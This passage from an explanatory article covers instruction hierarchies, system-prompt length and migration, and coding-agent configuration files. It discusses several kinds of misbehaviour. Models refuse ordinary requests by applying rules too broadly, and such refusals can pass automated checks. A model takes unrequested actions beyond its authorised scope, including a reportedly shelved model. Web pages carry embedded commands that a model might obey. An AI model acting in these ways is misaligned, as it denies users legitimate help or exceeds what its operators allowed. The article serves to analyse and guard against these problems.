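Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to people or publications of different standing. One version contrasted a chief executive with an intern, another an article in *Nature* with a personal blog, and a third a large majority of experts with a minority. The figures show how often the supposedly stronger side won when a response satisfied exactly one constraint:

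| Model | System prompt over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The researchers conclude that social cues, which appear constantly in pretraining text, influence models more than the roles that later training introduces. The results support this well for GPT-4o mini and for majority opinion, but less well elsewhere. Claude followed the executive in only about a third of cases, so it did not defer to rank, and Qwen's 54.0% is close to chance. The comparison with the first column is also uneven, because the user's constraint in that column had the advantage of sharing a message with the task, while the other columns had both constraints in one message.

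The study covers only single exchanges and simple formatting rules, and its models are now old. Newer benchmarks test more of what the shop's assistant would face. IH-Benchmark includes conflicts in tool outputs, and XIH-Bench includes conflicts between instructions in different languages, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* notes.

### Commands in text that is only information

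The shop's assistant opens a web page to find the delivery date and has no reason to obey the page's line about capital letters. OpenAI advises companies to put outside text in specially marked blocks or a structured format such as JSON, because it may otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to tell that text from the company's own instructions.

Models sometimes need to follow instructions in retrieved text, so a blanket ban, though simple, would block useful requests. A customer may ask the assistant to follow the steps on a page about descaling a kettle, and people expect a coding assistant to obey a project's instruction files, which can conflict with each other (see the next section). The Model Spec therefore lets higher-ranked sources delegate authority. In one of its examples, a company passes on a customer's written preferences and tells the model to use them only for style.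 The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of each response and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the thank-you but refuse a request for free shipping.

When nobody has specified how much authority a text has, the model has to judge whether to follow the commands in it. It should ignore commands that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first when a command might be intended but could have serious effects. In other cases it should make its best guess and state its assumption. These judgements are harder to train and test than a fixed order of priority, because the right response depends on what the user probably wanted.

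### What a stricter ranking costs

A model can also apply a higher-ranked rule too broadly. "Answer only in English" does not forbid helping a customer who writes in French, but a model trained on many conflicts might refuse anyway. Training on the five-level dataset also included 2,000 harmless pairs to prevent such refusals.

Training with checkers could make the problem worse. A refusal contains no emoji, names no competitor and reveals no PIN, so it can pass a check on any of these rules, much as the one-word apology "Sorry." passed the checks on length and commas. A test made up only of conflicts could also let needless refusals pass. The shop should also test ordinary requests that come close to its rules, and count needless refusals as failures.

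Interpreting a rule by its intent sometimes helps, but it can also extend the rule beyond its wording. The 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a company that describes its assistant as an agent for a recipe app. If a user asks for sports news, the model should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the company's instructions, even though the company never banned other subjects. Yet the Model Spec also says the model should never refuse unless the order of authority requires it. A company that wants its assistant to answer the occasional stray question would do better to say so in the prompt than to leave the model to guess.

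A strict ranking also keeps a company's bad rules in force. If the shop banned discussion of delivery dates during a strike and forgot to lift the ban afterwards, customers cannot override it and may not know it exists. OpenAI gives companies broad latitude, arguing that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That argument is weaker for a customer who has already paid for a kettle and can only ask this shop's assistant where it is.

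## Prompts in deployed assistants

People who use a chat assistant no longer need to supply the worked examples that GPT-3 required. But the companies that deploy these assistants now write long system prompts, because they can expect a tuned model to follow most of the rules in them.

### How long system prompts are

Anthropic publishes the core system prompt of its consumer apps. The version for Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has about 22,000 characters, or over 3,000 words. It would not have fitted into GPT-3's context window. A leaked version has 1,585 lines, according to alphasignalai, in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. Anthropic does not publish the prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, but Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* gives word counts from captured copies:

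| System prompt | Length |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, published core | over 3,000 words |
| Claude Fable 5, leaked version | 1,585 lines |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | 2,094 words |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, before a cut | 2,686 words |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, after the cut, memory on | 830 words |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, after the cut, memory off | 514 words |

The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, came across the unpublished part of the prompt when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. The published prompt no longer mentions this tool, but the model's answer included detailed rules for it. According to the model, blocks of text about memory, web search, files and other features follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but the length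 of the leaked version is consistent with it.

The longest part of the published prompt covers users' wellbeing, including what to avoid when someone mentions self-harm or an eating disorder. A general chat app needs this guidance because its users may raise any subject. The shop's assistant needs far less of it, but it needs rules about refunds that Anthropic could not write.

### Rules that move between the prompt and the training

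A developer who dislikes something a model does can add a rule to the prompt or train the model differently. A rule in the prompt works immediately, but the model has to process it with every request. Training takes longer, but the prompt then doesn't need the rule. A developer can therefore start with a rule in the prompt and delete it when a later model behaves correctly without it.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, tracked nine rules through the prompts of four models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. They include rules against emojis, lists and the words "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually". He concludes that each generation's training targets many of the existing rules and makes them unnecessary. Sometimes the improvement lasts, but the models' habit of using those three words came back.

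The published prompt for Fable 5 has no rule about the word "honestly". The Fable 5.1 prompt, which Willison quotes, has a rule against using "honestly", "genuinely" and "straightforward" because they sound insincere. Breunig calls the rule a "hot fix" and suggests that the habit was hard to train out or that Anthropic noticed it too late.

Anthropic has not explained these changes, so the link to training is Breunig's inference. A company may also remove a rule because it has changed its mind. Fable 5's prompt told the model never to thank people merely for getting in touch or ask them to keep talking to it, and Fable 5.1's prompt dropped this rule. Breunig wonders whether the rule ended conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product. Readers can't tell from either prompt whether Fable 5.1 learned the behaviour in training or Anthropic no longer wants it.

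Claude Code provides better evidence, because the same product uses different prompts for different models. According to Product Compass, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still got the full list of rules, such as not adding needless abstractions, when the stronger models got the short version. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. For Opus 4.8, the prompt's word count fell by 81% with memory off and 69% with it on.

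One of Claude's old rules was to write no code comments by default, keep any comment to one short line, and create planning documents only if the user asked. Anthropic replaced those 39 words with a 15-word instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including its comments and naming. Anthropic says the old rule was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need longer comments, but it accepted the tradeoff because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. Coding evaluations mostly test whether a program works, so they may not show whether the comments got better or worse.

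The most drastic cut Breunig found was to a rule about web searches, which went from 116 words to 17. The old version set one tool call for single facts, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research, repeated some of this, and gave two sample questions. The main sentence of the new version is "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig thinks the earlier model may have followed the numbers too literally, or that the new one had a lot of training on this task.

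The search rule is missing from Anthropic's published core prompt, so only the leaked copies document this change. But the old passages on formatting and wellbeing that Breunig quotes from the leak match the published text, which makes the rest of the leak more credible.

Other rules got longer. The definition of financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive grew from 14 words to 62. It now explicitly includes a savings balance, for example, and excludes a monthly rent payment. Breunig suspects that requests of this kind had caused enough mistakes to justify the rewrite.

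Some text also has to stay in the prompt because training cannot supply it in time. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Opus 5's prompt about the US export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. The events came after the model's training data ended, so the notice is its only source of information about them. Anthropic also added a long section against reproducing song lyrics to Fable 5.1's prompt, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. The shop's equivalent would be a product recall or a change in its returns policy.

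### What the developers' guides advise

Anthropic's general guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who does not know the company's habits. It advises writers to ask explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires. For example, a request for an analytics dashboard works better if it also asks for as many relevant features as possible. The guide also suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because whatever confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model.

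This advice makes prompts longer, but the guides to individual models mostly recommend removing text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends checking which instructions, tools and guardrails a more capable model still needs. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives the example of an instruction to "hold all findings for the final response", which developers added because some earlier models reported their progress too often. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates by default, so users may see nothing for minutes if this line stays in the prompt. Anthropic advises deleting such lines before adding new ones.

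The two kinds of advice are compatible. Developers should specify the result they want and cut the instructions that corrected an older model's tendencies.

Anthropic has also stopped recommending that developers show Claude examples of how to use a tool, because it found that the examples confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It now prefers to design the tool so that its use is obvious. For instance, if a task list accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" as a status, the model can work out how to keep the list. This finding concerns tools, and examples can still be useful elsewhere. Anthropic's own prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample exchange about a birthday banner and explains why the response is right.

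Some behaviour does not respond to written instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that telling the model to answer directly, without deliberating, did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Effort is a setting with five levels that controls how much the model reasons. At the default level, "high", Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. A developer who wants quick answers to easy questions has to lower the setting for those turns. Effort hardly affects the length of replies, which does respond to the prompt.

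In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI divides these controls differently by also treating response length as a setting, with "low" as a good starting point for concise responses.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed responses with lists and tables, and offers prompts with instructions to write plain, concise paragraphs.

 

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needs less of this. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI's guide to it suggests revisiting "be concise" instructions. 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the guide, explains that a model that already writes briefly can become hard to understand when prompted to write even less. In some of its suggested prompts, OpenAI therefore tells the model to include more, such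 as enough background for a reader who has not followed the work.

Anthropic did the opposite with Fable 5.1, adding a line to its published prompt that asks for focused, brief and concise responses. The same instruction can thus be useful for one current model and harmful for another. Anthropic's general guide tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model only, and to test it again before using it with another. The companies rarely publish the measurements behind such advice, which is another reason to test it.

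### Moving one prompt to a newer model

Suppose that the shop wrote this system prompt for an older Claude model and now wants to use Fable 5.2:

> You answer complaints for a shop that sells household goods.
>
> ALWAYS look up the order before you reply. Use 1 search for a simple question and 3 to 5 for a difficult one. Remember: always look up the order first.
>
> Hold all findings until your final reply.
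>
> Answer simple questions directly, without deliberating.
>
> Keep replies brief.
>
> Do not discuss delivery dates.
>
> Refunds above £100 need a manager's approval.

The shop can go through it line by line:

| Old instruction | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of searches | Replace with a general aim | A literal model may keep searching after it has found the answer |
| Second reminder to look up the order | Delete | Earlier Claude models sometimes needed repetition, according to Anthropic |
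| Hold all findings | Delete | The line corrected a habit of older models |
| Answer without deliberating | Lower the effort setting for simple questions | The instruction does not work at medium effort and above |
| Keep replies brief | Keep, and add what a reply must contain | The effort setting hardly affects length |
| No delivery dates | Delete | The strike that prompted the rule is over |
| Refund limit | Keep, and say what the model may do alone | Only the shop knows its policy |

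The new prompt could be:

> You answer complaints for a shop that sells household goods. Look up the order before you reply, and search as often as the question requires. Keep replies brief, but always state what the shop will do and by when. You may grant refunds of up to £100. For a larger refund, draft the reply and ask a manager to approve it before you send anything.

The migration hardly shortens the prompt, from 68 words to 65. The new prompt drops instructions about how to work and adds information about what the shop wants and allows. If the shop were moving to GPT-6.2 Astra instead, the first line to try removing would be "Keep replies brief".

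Before switching, the shop should run both prompts on the same complaints with the new model, and then try removing single lines. Small differences mean little, because with 200 complaints per prompt and a success rate of about 90%, two equally good prompts could easily differ by up to six percentage points by chance. The shop should also check behaviour that neither prompt mentions, because Yang and colleagues found that this was most likely to get worse when a model changes.

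A change to the system prompt should apply only to new conversations. Fable 5.2's API can reject a stored conversation if the system prompt has changed since the conversation began. 新浪科技 reports that editing earlier messages with GPT-6.2 discards the model's previous reasoning, which can lower the quality of answers and make the model repeat finished work.

### Literal obedience and inferred intent

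A model that follows its prompt literally is predictable, but the deployer has to write down every case that matters. A model that infers what the writer wanted needs a shorter prompt, but it can guess wrong or do more than anyone asked. Current models differ on this. Anthropic's general guide lists literal instruction-following as something to plan for with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lists initiative and scope for Sonnet 5.5.

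Many existing skills, which are files of instructions that a model loads for a certain kind of task, stopped working well with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Breunig attributes this to the newer models following instructions better, including the bad ones. He compares it to telling a child to clean his room and finding everything from the floor piled on the desk. The reviewer Mike Taylor got terrible slides from Fable with an old skill for presentations, and much better ones after deleting a good part of it. Bad instructions would have done less harm to the output of an older model that ignored half the details. This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on a single case, and the deleted text may also have contained contradictions.

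OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the same side effect. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's previous models and is also more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files. Unclear or conflicting guidance there can make it pause before the work is done. OpenAI strongly recommends checking all these files, and suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it stop, so developers can find the cause.

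GPT-6 Astra is also more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If p is the chance that the model has misunderstood, C the cost of correcting the mistake and A the cost of asking, it should ask when

p · C > A

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customer with the kettle wants a replacement instead of a refund, and that waiting for an answer takes five minutes. If the model only drafts a reply, an employee can correct a mistake in one minute. The expected time lost to a mistake is 0.1 minutes, so the model should go ahead. If it pays out the refund and reversing the payment takes an hour, the expected loss is six minutes, so it should ask first.

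OpenAI's suggested prompts set similar limits on when a model should act without asking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests telling the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work, and to finish reversible steps without asking for permission. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that it can undo, and to report them. The model should stop only if the scope changes substantially, something truly blocks the work, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is destructive or irreversible. These prompts are several paragraphs long, so getting a model to infer intent correctly can take as much text as spelling out the task.

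A model can ask for permission to do work the user has already requested, or it can make fixes and extensions that nobody requested. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 has a section on each problem. Unrequested actions can be serious when the model controls software or money. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and the model reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI reports that the released GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol.

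The shop's prompt should set the refund limit as a literal rule, because it is easy to state and a wrong guess costs money. The prompt can leave the tone of an apology to the model's judgement, because tone is hard to specify and easy to correct.

### Configuration files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents also write standing instructions, in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file is called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many other tools. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md. Programmers can find plenty of advice on these files, such as keeping them under about 300 lines, but hardly anyone had tested it by changing one feature at a time.

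McMillan did so in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so each occurrence shows that it followed the file. McMillan varied four features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines |
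| Position of the instruction | Five positions from top to bottom |
| Number of files | One file, two files, or two plus separate files for subfolders |
| Contradiction | None, or a second file that forbids such comments inside functions |

None of the four features had a detectable effect on compliance. For length and contradiction, the data were 10 to 20 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The data gave no such support for the absence of an effect from position or number of files. The experiment had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point change in compliance due to any of the features, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change due to length.

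This is consistent with the evidence that models struggle with many rules at once, because McMillan measured only whether the agent followed one very simple instruction among other text, not whether it followed everything in a 500-line file. The result suggests that agents don't miss a clear rule just because the file is long. The result on contradictory instructions is also limited, because it covers only one pair. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own Claude Code sessions, they found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". They report that Claude can usually work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully first.

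What the agent was working on mattered more than the file. Compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between two tasks of similar size, rebuilding a sidebar and creating a dashboard page. It also changed during a session. With each further function, the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) fell by about 5.6% on average. If an agent started at 90%, this rate would bring it down to about 79% after 15 more functions:

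9 · 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8, and 3.8 / (1 + 3.8) ≈ 0.79

The actual decline was less regular, and much of it occurred in the first three or four functions. It was detectable in two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, but it appeared again in a second project and with Opus 4.6.

An agent can follow an instruction file faithfully without benefiting from it. McMillan cites a study from ETH Zurich that tested AGENTS.md files on real Python tasks. The files tended to reduce the share of tasks that agents completed, and raised the cost of running the agents by over 20%. The study did not identify which features of the files were responsible, but the agents may have done worse because they obeyed instructions that the tasks did not need. A post about GPT-6 Astra archived by The Code gives the example of a file that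 makes the agent read a stack of documents before every edit, even to fix a typo.

Current advice from both companies fits this result. Anthropic recommends a short CLAUDE.md that briefly describes the project's purpose and focuses on its pitfalls, such as having to keep all type definitions in one file. It also recommends putting instructions for occasional jobs, such as checking finished work, in separate files that the agent opens when needed. According to 新浪科技, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 tells programmers to include only what the agent cannot learn from the code, tests and documentation. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises revisiting these files to avoid bloated context.

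Shared projects complicate this, because contributors may use different models. According to the post archived by The Code, guidance that helps OpenAI's smaller models, Sol and Luna, may constrain Astra too much. A team can keep project facts in the shared file and move corrections for a particular model into each programmer's personal file. If every function needs a certain comment, a program that checks the finished code is safer than any wording of the rule, since the agent may comply at first and omit the comment a few functions later.
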